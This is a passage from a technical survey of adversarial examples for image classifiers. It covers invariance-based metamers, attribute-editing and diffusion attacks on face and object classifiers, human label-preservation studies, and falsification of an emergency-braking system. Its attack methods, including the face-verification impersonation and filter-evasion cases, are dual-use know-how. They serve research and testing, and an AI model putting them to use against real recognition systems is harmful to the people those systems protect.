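Most networks lose information from layer to layer, which makes it hard to see what information they didn't use. Jacobsen and colleagues used a fully invertible RevNet, which loses nothing because it turns $d$ pixel values into $d$ other numbers from which it can recover the image exactly. The first few numbers, $z_s$, are the logits, and the classifier doesn't use the rest, $z_n$. For a digit image with 784 pixel values and ten classes, $z_s$ has 10 numbers and $z_n$ has 774. The network is about as accurate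 as some standard ones, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5%, against 28.7% for VGG-19 and 30.4% for ResNet-18.

The attack takes the logits of one image $x_1$ and the ignored variables of another image $x_2$, then runs the network backwards:

$$x_{\text{met}}=F^{-1}\big(z_s(x_1),\,z_n(x_2)\big).$$

The network gives the new image exactly the same scores as $x_1$, but the image looks like $x_2$. If the ignored variables were nuisance content for people too, the new image would show the object from $x_1$ in a different style.

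Such an image is called a metamer. The word comes from colour vision, where two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical to people (*MAME*, 2025). Here the two images look different to people, but the network does not distinguish between them.

A colour attack changes the model's label for an image but not people's, and a metamer does the reverse. Jacobsen and colleagues call the model's failure on the colour attack excessive sensitivity and its failure on the metamer excessive invariance. An image that exposes excessive invariance is an invariance-based adversarial example. They call the change from $x_1$ to the metamer a "semantic" disturbance.

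The same picture can count as either failure, depending on which image it is compared with. Suppose a metamer looks like a ship but has the logits of a dog photograph. Its content differs from that of the dog photograph, yet the model classifies both the same way. It also has much the same content as a photograph of the ship, but the model classifies the two differently, which makes the metamer an ordinary adversarial example. Jacobsen and colleagues point out this equivalence themselves.

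### Spheres, digits and photographs

They first tested the attack on a problem where a formula gives the correct label. Each input is a point in 100 dimensions, and the network must classify whether it lies on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 10. The label depends only on the point's distance from the centre, so distance is class content, and rotating the point about the centre changes only nuisance content. The RevNet reached 100% accuracy, but in the plane through a point and its metamer, any point could be moved from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

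A simpler classifier shows how this can happen. It measures a point's length using only the first 99 coordinates and labels the point "outer" if that length exceeds 5.5. Leaving out one coordinate barely changes the length of a typical point, with 10 becoming about 9.95. But raising an inner point's last coordinate to about 9.95 moves the point to the outer sphere, while the classifier still measures a length of about 1. Jacobsen and colleagues confirmed that a classifier of this kind can be perfect on ordinary test points, but its accuracy fell to chance when they changed the last coordinate.

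With MNIST digits and ImageNet photographs, the metamers again looked like the image that supplied the ignored variables. On ImageNet, the probabilities of all 1,000 classes stayed the same.

To check that the result was not specific to invertible networks, the researchers also attacked a standard ResNet-152. They adjusted one image's pixels over 3,000 gradient steps until its logits nearly matched those of another image, while preserving the first image's visible content. This is weaker evidence of invariance because sensitivity to small changes could also explain the result, as an ordinary targeted pixel attack also starts from a photograph and changes its logits.

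Better evidence comes from a second classifier, trained on MNIST using only the variables that the first classifier did not use. Its test error was 0.34%, slightly below the 0.39% of the original logits. The nuisance variables therefore identified the digit just as well as the logits did.

### Why ordinary training allows this

An invertible network preserves all the information in the image, so $I(y;x)=I(y;z_s,z_n)$. Adding and subtracting $H(y\mid z_s)$ splits this into two parts:

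$$\begin{aligned}I(y;z_s,z_n)&=\big[H(y)-H(y\mid z_s)\big]+\big[H(y\mid z_s)-H(y\mid z_s,z_n)\big]\\&=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n\mid z_s).\end{aligned}$$

The last term is what $z_n$ adds for someone who already knows $z_s$. Swapping the two sets of variables gives the same total:

$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_n)+I(y;z_s\mid z_n).$$

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, increases $I(y;z_s)$. Once the logits $z_s$ determine the label, the ignored variables $z_n$ add no information about it and training cannot increase $I(y;z_s)$ further, however much $z_n$ would reveal on its own. In the example with perfectly matching backgrounds, the logits could therefore encode the background, leaving the ears to the ignored variables.

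Jacobsen and colleagues therefore proposed the independence cross-entropy loss. It adds a nuisance classifier $D$, which tries to read the label from $z_n$:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{D}\ -\sum_i y_i\log \tilde F_\theta(x)_i+\sum_i y_i\log D(z_n)_i.$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\tilde F_\theta(x)_i$ is the main network's probability for class $i$. The first sum is ordinary cross-entropy. The nuisance classifier is trained to raise the second sum by predicting the label well, and the main network is trained to lower it by removing label information from $z_n$. A further term pushes $z_n$ toward a simple distribution that is independent of the logits.

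They also give a theorem about what happens when the images change from the training distribution $\mathcal D$ to a shifted one, $\mathcal D_{Adv}$. It makes three assumptions:

- training has succeeded completely, so $I_{\mathcal D}(y;z_n)=0$;
- the shift does not make the ignored variables more informative, so $I_{\mathcal D_{Adv}}(y;z_n)\le I_{\mathcal D}(y;z_n)$;
- the logits do not become more informative in combination with the ignored variables, so $I_{\mathcal D_{Adv}}(y;z_s\mid z_n)\le I_{\mathcal D_{Adv}}(y;z_s)$.

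The first two mean that $z_n$ carries no label information after the shift either. By the chain rule, $I_{\mathcal D_{Adv}}(y;x)$ then equals $I_{\mathcal D_{Adv}}(y;z_s\mid z_n)$, which is at most $I_{\mathcal D_{Adv}}(y;z_s)$. The logits cannot carry more information than the image they come from, so

$$I_{\mathcal D_{Adv}}(y;z_s)=I_{\mathcal D_{Adv}}(y;x).$$

The logits contain all the information about the label that remains in the shifted images. The printed theorem has $I_{\mathcal D}(y;x)$ on the right, which is all the information about the label in the original images, but the proof doesn't establish that. For example, a shift that replaced every image with noise would satisfy all three assumptions and leave the logits with no information about the label.

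Even the proved version does not guarantee correct answers. Mutual information measures how much the best possible decoder could recover from the logits. If a shift swapped the scores for cats and dogs, the mutual information would be unchanged, but the model would label cats as dogs and dogs as cats.

### How well the new loss worked

On MNIST, the new loss left test error almost unchanged, at 0.38%. In the examples shown, changing the ignored variables now altered a digit's style but not which digit it was.

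For a harder test, the researchers made shiftMNIST, which adds a second clue to the class of each training image. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the edge of the image indicates the class, and the test images lack that pixel. In the other, each class has its own type of background texture, and the test images pair digits and textures at random. The table gives error rates in per cent on the shifted test images.

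| Network and loss | Pixel clue removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8 | 87.8 |
| Invertible RevNet, cross-entropy | 57.1 | 73.7 |
| Invertible RevNet, independence cross-entropy | 34.7 | 60.0 |

Jacobsen and colleagues report improvements of almost 38 and around 28 percentage points, but those figures compare a network trained with the new loss to the ResNet. Changing only the loss on the same network gives improvements of 22 and 14 points. Even with the new loss, the network gets 60% of readable digits wrong, so it still depends heavily on the texture.

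The theorem's first assumption did not hold in practice either. After training with the new loss, a new classifier could still identify the digit from the ignored variables 72.3% of the time, compared with about 10% by guessing. Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to uncertainty, implies that those variables still carried at least 1.6 of the label's 3.3 bits of information. Jacobsen and colleagues say the loss removed most of the label information, which seems too generous.

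### Robustness that makes invariance worse

Tramèr and colleagues found that training against small pixel changes made excessive invariance worse on MNIST. Their automatic attack takes a digit and finds the closest training image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations. When the aim is to alter few pixels, it copies over only part of the difference between the two images. The researchers kept the altered images that people gave a new label and checked how often each model gave that label too.

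When few pixels were changed, an undefended network matched human judgements on 80% of these images, and five defended models matched them on 27% to 58%. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.4, the undefended network matched them on 51% and the defended models on 8% to 27%. Some of these changes go beyond what the defences were designed for, so not every failure contradicts the robustness claimed for a defence.

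One defence came with a proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 to each pixel value could alter its correct answer. On 100 automatically edited digits within that limit, it matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's new labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%). On 50 digits edited by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the edit has changed which label is correct.

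Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to features that predict the label in the dataset and are also hard to disturb. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST, but presumably helps little with digits in general. Rotating and shifting digits during training reduced the problem, but models trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended model.

Pixel training seems to have the opposite effect on a network's internal variables. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Engstrom and colleagues showing that it is hard to find images with different content but nearly the same logits for robust models. Pixel training may therefore make metamers harder to construct while making the final label too stable.

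Tests with people partly support this. According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), Feather and colleagues generated metamers for over a dozen vision models in 2023 and asked people to sort them into 16 classes. People could still recognise some metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people sorted them with near-chance accuracy. Adversarial training helped more than the other remedies tried but did not close the gap between models and people. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable.

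The results depend on the search method, though. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to find images that a network treats alike. Its images were further from the originals than metamers were, yet for the late layers of standard networks they were much easier to classify. An image that looks like noise is also a different failure from a picture of a ship that produces a dog's logits. Tramèr and colleagues' definition excludes noise-like images because it requires that people can label the new image.

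### Editing attributes and keeping the class

An attacker using a split like this to produce semantic adversarial examples has to keep what people use to label the image and vary the rest. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation*, used a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and rebuilds the image from it. One training term pushes the numbers to be independent, so that each controls a single property. A classifier removes class information from the part of the code the attack will change. The attack then tries random changes to one or a few numbers, decodes the result and checks how the target model classifies it. Changing the thickness of the strokes in a 7, for instance, made a classifier label it a 1.

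Faces need a richer description. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) used two existing face editors, Fader Networks and AttGAN, which have numerical controls for attributes such as glasses or age. It used gradients to adjust these controls to fool a classifier that labelled faces as male or female with 99.7% accuracy. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent on 500 faces after this search, and after taking the worst of ten random settings.

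| Attributes changed | Editor | Gradient search | Worst of ten random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | Fader | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Age | Fader | 35.0 | 96.0 |
| Nose shape | Fader | 14.0 | 90.0 |
| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | Fader | 1.0 | 81.0 |
| Glasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | AttGAN | 70.4 | 32.8 |
| The same five and eyebrows | AttGAN | 39.4 | 40.4 |

Gradients clearly helped with Fader Networks. With AttGAN, they did much worse than random settings for five attributes and about as well for six, so they need to be compared with random sampling here, just as they do for camera poses.

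*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) attacked face verification, where a network decides whether two photographs show the same person. The attack aims to make an edited face pass as a particular other person. An image-editing network first changes one attribute, such as hair colour, and the attack then blends the original and edited versions. Blending the old and new attribute values with a single weight succeeded in 0.08% of attempts against one ResNet-101, while blending the editing network's internal feature maps, with a separate weight for every entry, succeeded in nearly 100%.

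Qiu and colleagues suggest that the feature maps give the attack more freedom. This freedom also weakens the claim that the attribute fooled the network, because so many weights allow local changes, as the surface normals did in rendered scenes. The 0.08% result is a cleaner measure of the effect of hair colour itself. It doesn't contradict the results on Fader Networks, because impersonating a particular person is much harder than flipping one of two labels.

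The feature-map attack transferred well, succeeding on 67.7% of attempts against the commercial service Face++, compared with 56.1% for the best pixel attack tested and 47.5% for editing the face first and then running Carlini-Wagner on it. A defence trained on PGD images was 46.7% accurate against PGD and 10% against this attack.

### Searching with diffusion models

Newer attacks use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the usual method. The attacker runs the process in reverse to find a noisy latent image that regenerates the photograph, adjusts that latent image by gradient to fool the classifier, and then removes the noise. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) presents two variants.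 One fine-tunes the latent image, the diffusion model or both, and the other uses a mask to mix in part of a second image's latent representation.

The recipe does not guarantee that the image keeps its class. *SCA* (2024) reports that even small changes to the latent image can greatly alter the final picture. It does not change the text description that guides the diffusion model, because that description carries much of the picture's meaning.

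Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, put these attacks on a more principled footing. They treat an adversarial example as a random draw from a product of two distributions:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x^*)\ \propto\ p_{\text{vic}}(x^*\mid y_{\text{tar}})\;p_{\text{dis}}(x^*\mid x).$$

The first factor is high where the attacked classifier returns the target label $y_{\text{tar}}$, and the second is high where the new image resembles the original. Penalising squared $L_2$ distance is equivalent to using a bell curve centred on the original image as the second factor. Zhang and colleagues replace the bell curve with a generative model. For a digit, they train the model on shifted, rotated and warped copies of that digit, so the person who selects the copies decides what counts as nuisance content. For a photograph, they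 fine-tune a diffusion model on that one picture, then push each denoising step slightly towards a wrong label, with a constant $c$ setting the strength of the push.

On MNIST, five people still recognised the original digit in 92.6% of the altered images. Of these images, 61.4% fooled an undefended version of the attacked network, compared with 15% to 17% for PGD and two other attacks. The 100% success rate on the attacked network itself means little, because the procedure discards failures. On ImageNet, the strongest setting fooled other networks and defences 59.6% of the time on average. Natural Color Fool's rate was higher, at 66.2%, but people spotted its edits far more easily. The method is also slow, because it trains or fine-tunes a model for every image.

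### How class content leaks

Zhang and colleagues' formula helps explain why these images often show traces of the wrong class. A classifier that has learned what a 1 looks like gives a high score for "1" mostly to images that resemble a 1, so the product of the two distributions is largest for images that resemble both the original digit and a 1. With an ordinary distance penalty, their samples showed traces of both. To limit this on MNIST, they used the Carlini-Wagner objective, which stops rewarding increases in the target class's score once it is the highest.

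Attributes also occur together in the data. Moustaches are much more common on men, so adding one to a woman's face may change the label that people give as well as the classifier's. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that semantic attributes cannot be perfectly decoupled in practice. Wang, Chen and colleagues note that forcing the numbers in a latent code to be more independent makes the rebuilt images blurrier. A classifier used to strip out class information can remove only the information it detects.

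Li, Jiang and Ma (2024) give a possible example of leakage in *Transcending Adversarial Perturbations*. Their generator has separate codes for the label, random noise and two other properties. An auxiliary network has to recover the label and the two properties from the finished image, which keeps the mutual information between codes and image high. The attack fixes the label code and varies the two properties. In one series, a gap opens in the lower left of a 0 and widens until the classifier labels it a 7. At some point people might also stop calling it a 0, even though the label code hasn't changed.

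Almost every digit that fooled the attacked network also fooled a ResNet-18, while PGD images with the same average $L_2$ distance transferred about 3% of the time. Li and colleagues count the high transfer rate as a strength. It is also a reason to have people check the labels, because if some digits really had changed class, every good classifier would give the new class and be marked wrong. Another check is to train a new classifier on only the codes that the attack varies. If it can predict the class, those codes carry some class content.

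None of these attacks optimises mutual information over nuisance content directly. Yi, Mudumbai and Xu (2020), in *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning*, come closest, with an attack that destroys as much label information as a limited budget $B$ allows:

$$\min_{\delta}\ I(y;x+\delta)\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb E\,\|\delta\|_2^2\le B.$$

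This attack targets the class content itself, leaving less information for any model or person to use. It therefore needs no particular model and transfers between models by definition. With a large enough perturbation budget, it produces images that nobody can label.

Their mathematics does show why using more than one cue helps. Suppose the goal is to recover a number drawn from a bell curve with variance 1, and the attacker's budget is 0.25. If the input contains one copy of the number, the best attack leaves 1 bit of information. If it contains four copies and the total budget is the same, 2 bits remain. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation*, use the same measure for defence, training a network so that its output shares more information with the natural patterns in an image and less with the adversarial ones.

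## Checking that people still see the same object

Limits on hue, camera angle or nuisance content are only a proxy for human judgement, so researchers also have to show the images to people. They could ask these people three different questions, but they often merge them in their papers.

| Test | Question for people | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Label preservation | What is this? | anyone who counts the model's answer as an error |
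| Realism | Does this look like a genuine photograph? | anyone who expects the same error on real photographs, or who wants to train on the images |
| Imperceptibility | Has someone modified this? | an attacker who must escape notice |

An image can keep its label without looking genuine, and the reverse is also possible. A dog turned green is still recognisable as a dog but looks modified. A handwritten 3 redrawn as a neat 5 looks genuine, but its label has changed. An unaltered computer model of a bus is still obviously a bus, though nobody would mistake it for a photograph.

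A robustness test may only need changes that preserve the label. A detector that misses a bus when the camera moves has made an error, even if the picture is plainly computer-generated. Preserving the label is also enough for some attackers. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who posts compromising images of another person and wants to evade an automatic filter. The victim must be recognisable, but it doesn't matter if viewers notice the editing. An attacker wearing a disguise has a harder task, because security guards must not notice the disguise.

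The guards don't know what the attacker normally looks like, though, so they can't compare the disguise with the original face. People spot a change more easily when they can see the original alongside it, and Gilmer and colleagues add that it depends on how long people look and how motivated they are. A claim that a change is imperceptible should therefore state the viewing conditions.

### The definition in SCOOTER

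*SCOOTER*, the evaluation framework by Fazlija and colleagues, includes a formal definition of an unrestricted adversarial example, meaning one made without a pixel-norm bound. It assumes that the original image $x$ has exactly one correct label and that the model $F$ gets it right. Let $\Omega(x)$ again be the label people give to $x$, or the most common one if they disagree, and let $r(x)$ be their rating of how real or modified it looks. The altered image $x^*$ must meet three conditions:

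$$\Omega(x^*)=\Omega(x),\qquad F(x^*)\neq\Omega(x^*),\qquad \big|\mathbb E[r(x^*)]-\mathbb E[r(x)]\big|\le\Delta.$$

People's most common label must stay the same, the model must give a different one, and the average ratings of altered and original images must differ by no more than a tolerance $\Delta$, which the study sets at 0.2 on a scale from −2 to +2. The study compares altered images with the kind of image the originals came from, so an altered cartoon only has to look like other cartoons. There is no separate condition for realism.

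The label condition is fairly weak. If everyone recognised the original and only 40% recognised the altered version, the image would still pass as long as no other label was more popular. The third condition compares averages, so an attack can pass even if a few of its images are obviously modified. This condition is also stricter than necessary for semantic adversarial examples, since an image of a green dog would fail it even if the image fooled a classifier.

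### Six attacks and 346 participants

Fazlija and colleagues tested three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks. The colour attacks were Hosseini and Poovendran's HSV shift (which the study calls SemAdv), cAdv and Natural Color Fool. The diffusion attacks were DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP (the study's name for Zhang, Zhang and Wischik's method). The researchers applied all six to the same 2,966 single-object ImageNet photographs, aiming to fool a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small pixel changes.

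The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants first had to read five colour-vision plates correctly, then pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. The researchers made those pairs with ordinary photo-editing software to avoid training people on any particular attack. Of 128 people invited for the HSV experiment, 17 failed the colour test and 16 failed the comprehension test. All had reported normal colour vision, and some of the colour-test failures were probably due to inattention, because many people never chose the option for a plate with no digit.

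Each participant then rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more images served as attention checks, and anyone who failed two was excluded. The 346 people who completed the study gave 34,600 ratings.

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the gap between real and altered images exceeds 0.2. An attack passes only if the data rule out a gap that large in either direction. An ordinary significance test would be unsuitable because it tests for a difference, and a study with too few people may find none even when the difference is large.

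| Attack | Fooled the model (%) | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSV shift | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed. Even AdvPP's gap is more than five times the tolerance. A seventh attack, designed to transfer between models, also failed, with a gap of 1.01, and fooled the model on only 3.6% of images.

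The tolerance of 0.2 is a little odd because it roughly reflects how much the average rating of real photographs varies with who takes part, rather than how large a gap would matter to an attacker. Fazlija and colleagues simulated many groups of 50 participants from the first three experiments. In the most variable experiment, the average rating of real photographs ranged from 0.75 to 1.11. The choice of tolerance doesn't change the result here, because all seven attacks would have failed at any tolerance up to 1.

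People also rated real photographs lower when the changes to the altered ones were subtle. In the AdvPP experiment, real photographs averaged 0.59, and people took about 23 minutes instead of the usual 18 or 19. Apparently they became suspicious of all the images, so ratings of altered images mean little without ratings of real ones from the same session.

I expect casual viewers to notice less than these participants, who had signed up to detect modified images and had just read a guide to the signs of editing. The choice of model probably matters too. Fazlija and colleagues suggest the colour attacks may have needed more obvious changes to fool a network with this kind of training.

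Failing this test does not show that the label changed, because nobody asked participants to name the object. In one example, Natural Color Fool turned a green lizard an unrealistic red. People can easily notice the edit and still see a lizard, though they may no longer call it a green one. ACA raises a more serious doubt because its images only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn in an abstract way. Of these images, 53% fooled all four of the other networks tested. Either the attack transfers very well or some of the objects are no longer recognisable, and we can't determine which from ratings of modification.

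### GPT-4o as a first screen

A study like this costs about $293 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues tried giving the same rating task to GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model for text and images. Rating all 2,966 altered images from a fully successful attack would have cost about $4.90.

GPT-4o rated 95.8% of the real photographs positively. It rated 89.1% of the HSV images negatively, along with 90.2% of the cAdv images, 94.7% of the Natural Color Fool images and 88.7% of the DiffAttack images. But it gave negative ratings to only 61.4% of the ACA images and 29.5% of the AdvPP images. Its average rating for the AdvPP images was +0.50, while people's average was −0.52.

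The screen was therefore useful for rejecting clumsy attacks, but a pass meant little, because GPT-4o did worst on the attack that people also found hardest to spot. Newer models may do better, but researchers would need to compare their judgements with human ratings too, and do a separate comparison if they wanted to use the models to check labels.

### Studies that asked for the label

Jain and colleagues recruited 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks, and showed each of them 15 semantic counterexamples. People named the object correctly 98% of the time. They also saw the original image next to the altered one and rated the realism of the change from 1 to 10. The mean rating was 6.35.

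The 98% accuracy is good evidence that the camera and shape changes mostly preserved the label. But about nine of the 450 answers were wrong, and without answers for unaltered renders we can't tell whether the changes caused those mistakes. If everyone saw the same 15 images, the survey also covers only 15 scenes. The realism score of 6.35 is harder to interpret, because it is only slightly above 5.5, the midpoint of the 1 to 10 scale, and there is no score for an unaltered render to compare it with.

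In a larger study, *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) altered the internal settings of an image generator to fool a classifier. Three people labelled each of 4,800 altered images, and the majority was right for 99.2% of them. In a separate test, people judged 70.8% to 74.3% of such images to be real, depending on which settings the attack had changed. They judged only 74.7% of the generator's unaltered images to be real, so the attack itself lowered the share by less than four percentage points.

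A human check is more demanding when the wrong answers include the attack's target label, because people can then make the same mistake the attack is meant to cause in the model. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026) adds a second object to the background to help mislead the classifier. Three people chose the main subject of each image from four labels, including the target label. The majority chose the original subject in 5,398 of 5,400 images.

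Even so, the 99.96% should be read with caution. Many of the 5,400 images hadn't fooled the model, and those may have been easier for people too. In a third of the images, the object added to the background was meant to belong to the target class. If a picture of a dog also contains a school bus, "school bus" is a questionable answer but not an absurd one. The same problem occurs in ordinary photographs. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), people agreed with 22% of the labels that networks gave to adversarial images, often because the labelled object was in the picture. Researchers running a label study should therefore also ask participants whether the model's answer fits.

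Jiang and colleagues also show that an attack can succeed more often while preserving less of the image's content. When they strengthened a rival attack, NatADiff, its success rate rose from 31.8% to 98.8%. But the share of image pairs in which software could find the subject both before and after the attack fell from 68% to 51%.

### What FID and LPIPS measure

Many papers replace people with an automatic score. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares two sets of images. It runs each set through an Inception network, which turns every image into a list of features, and then compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets of features:

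$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

A low FID means that the two sets of images have similar statistics, but FID doesn't compare each altered image with its original. Suppose an attack turned every cat picture in a collection into one of the dog pictures, and every dog picture into one of the cat pictures. The collection would contain the same images as before, so the FID would be zero, even though the correct label for every image had changed.

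LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two images by running both through a trained network and adding up the differences between their features at matching positions, using weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. But looking alike is different from having the same label. Turning a bus raises the score because its features move, while closing the small gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8 may barely raise it.

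Jain and colleagues used both scores as evidence of realism, though they note that FID may not suit the purpose. With their semantic Carlini-Wagner attack, LPIPS averaged 0.27 for aeroplanes and 0.60 for buses. They also used LPIPS to weight images when measuring their value for retraining, giving less weight to those far from their originals. This weighting penalises large camera movements, even though a bus seen from the side is just as real as one seen from the front.

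The scores do not track visible modification well either. Fazlija and colleagues tested a version of FID with a newer network, and it ranked Natural Color Fool best and AdvPP worst, the reverse of people's ranking. Sample size probably explains part of this, because distances of this kind come out too high for small samples, and AdvPP supplied about 240 images, compared with more than 2,700 for Natural Color Fool. But scores for individual images also did poorly. Of 15 such measures, including LPIPS, TOPIQ was the most consistent, and its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.46 for the HSV shift, 0.10 for AdvPP and −0.06 for cAdv. Even a perfect correlation with those ratings wouldn't show that an image's original label is still correct.

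### A small label-preservation study

Suppose a colour attack has fooled a classifier on 600 of 1,000 photographs, and we want to know how many of the 600 still show the same thing to people. A modest study could work as follows.

1. Start with photographs that contain one clear object. *SCOOTER* does this by removing images with several possible labels. Draw 200 of the 600 successful images at random, without picking the best-looking ones.
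2. Add 200 unmodified photographs from the same classes, using different originals so that nobody sees two versions of one picture. For rendered or generated images, use unaltered output from the same renderer or generator.
3. Mix the images and show them one at a time, without mentioning attacks. Offer the correct label, the model's wrong label, two other plausible labels, "something else" and "can't tell", in random order. Afterwards, ask whether the model's label also fits.
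4. Get five people to label each image, and decide in advance that the label survives if at least four choose the correct one. If colour matters to the label, test their colour vision first.

If each person answers wrongly on 5% of clear images, the four-out-of-five rule in the last step wrongly rejects 2.3% of them. Requiring all five to agree would reject 22.6%. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) does require unanimity, but for choosing clear pictures of birds and bicycles for a contest, where discarding good images does little harm. In a study that estimates a rate, requiring unanimity would make the attack look less effective than it is.

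Now suppose the label survives in 190 of the 200 altered images, a proportion $p$ of 0.95. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}=\frac{0.9596\pm0.0317}{1.0192},$$

with $n=200$ and $z=1.96$. The interval runs from 91.0% to 97.3%. The attack's 60% success rate therefore becomes about 57% once we remove images whose label changed, or between 55% and 58% if we allow for uncertainty about the labels.

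The sample size $n$ is the number of images rather than the 1,000 answers, because five people looking at the same ambiguous picture tend to make the same mistake. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of altering exercises to stop students cheating with AI, collected 900 judgements on 300 pairs of images. Excluding "unsure" answers, 97.8% of the judgements were that both images showed the same content, with an interval from 95.3% to 99.0%. That is about the width that 300 independent results would give, while 900 would give a narrower interval, from 96.6% to 98.6%.

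Comparison with the unmodified photographs shows how much of the loss is due to the attack. If 196 of those 200 keep their label, the rate for the attack's images is three percentage points lower. Combining the two Wilson intervals by Newcombe's method puts the difference between −0.8 and 7.1 points, which is consistent with the attack having no effect on people's labels or changing about one in 14. More images would narrow this range, while more people per image would mostly reduce the effect of careless answers.

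Someone should also look at the ten failures. If they are spread across many classes, they may just be difficult pictures. If eight of them are Granny Smith apples turned red, the attack should exclude that class, and the 95% is a poor estimate of how often people recognise the other classes.

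## Checking whether an error breaks the system's specification

After people confirm that an image keeps its label, engineers check whether the model's error breaks the system-level specification, the requirement on the whole system. They simulate the system with the error in it and search for a run that violates the specification, which is called falsification.

### Scoring a run by its closest call

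Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Dreossi and colleagues use it to require a car with automatic emergency braking to stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle throughout a run:

$$G_{[0,T]}\big(\|x_{\text{car}}-x_{\text{obstacle}}\|_2\ge 2\big).$$

$G_{[0,T]}$ means "at every moment from 0 to $T$", and the norm is the distance between the car and the obstacle. A run either meets the requirement or violates it, but STL also gives the run a robustness value, which measures by how much. (This is a property of one run, unlike a model's robustness to attack.) If $d(t)$ is the distance at time $t$, the value is

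$$\rho=\min_{0\le t\le T}\big(d(t)-2\big).$$

Suppose a simulator records the distance once a second while the car brakes:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 20.0 | 11.0 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Distance minus 2 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The robustness value is 0.6, so the car met the requirement with 60 centimetres to spare. A negative value would mean a violation.

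The value helps a search because it distinguishes between runs that a pass-or-fail test would treat alike. Suppose a search darkens the scene in steps and gets values of 3.1, 1.9 and 0.6. All three runs pass, but the falling values are a reason to try an even darker scene, which might fail with a value of −0.4.

Longer requirements combine such values by simple rules. If two conditions must both hold, the robustness is the smaller of their values. If a condition must hold at least once, the robustness is its largest value over time. Negating a condition reverses the sign of its value. The minimums and maximums give the function sharp corners, so most falsification tools use search methods that need no gradient.

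### A perfect classifier and a hopeless one

A search over speeds and distances is manageable, but a search over every picture the camera might take is not. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, divide the work so that most of it needs no pictures:

1. Replace the classifier with an imaginary one that is always right, simulate the system over the permitted speeds and distances, and record where it meets the specification.
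2. Do the same with an imaginary classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the cases that are safe with the first and unsafe with the second. These form the region of uncertainty, the only place where the classifier's answers seem to matter.
4. Generate scenes within that region and find the ones that the real classifier mislabels.
5. Return each mislabelled scene to the full simulation and compute the robustness value.

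If $U^+$ and $U^-$ are the sets of safe cases from the first two steps, the region of uncertainty is $U^+\setminus U^-$. Cases outside $U^+$ also violate the specification, but a better classifier can't fix them.

Suppose a car that can brake at 6 metres per second squared approaches a stationary obstacle. Its classifier can recognise the obstacle from up to 60 metres away, and a radar always detects it within 30 metres. From a speed of $v$ metres per second, the car needs $v^2/12$ metres to stop. If we ignore reaction time, the robustness value is the distance at which braking starts, minus the braking distance, minus 2 metres. If the classifier is perfect, the car starts braking at once, but if it never recognises the obstacle, the car starts braking only when the radar detects it.

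| Speed (m/s) | Starting distance (m) | Braking distance (m) | Robustness, always right | Robustness, always wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50 | 18.8 | 29.3 | 9.3 | safe either way |
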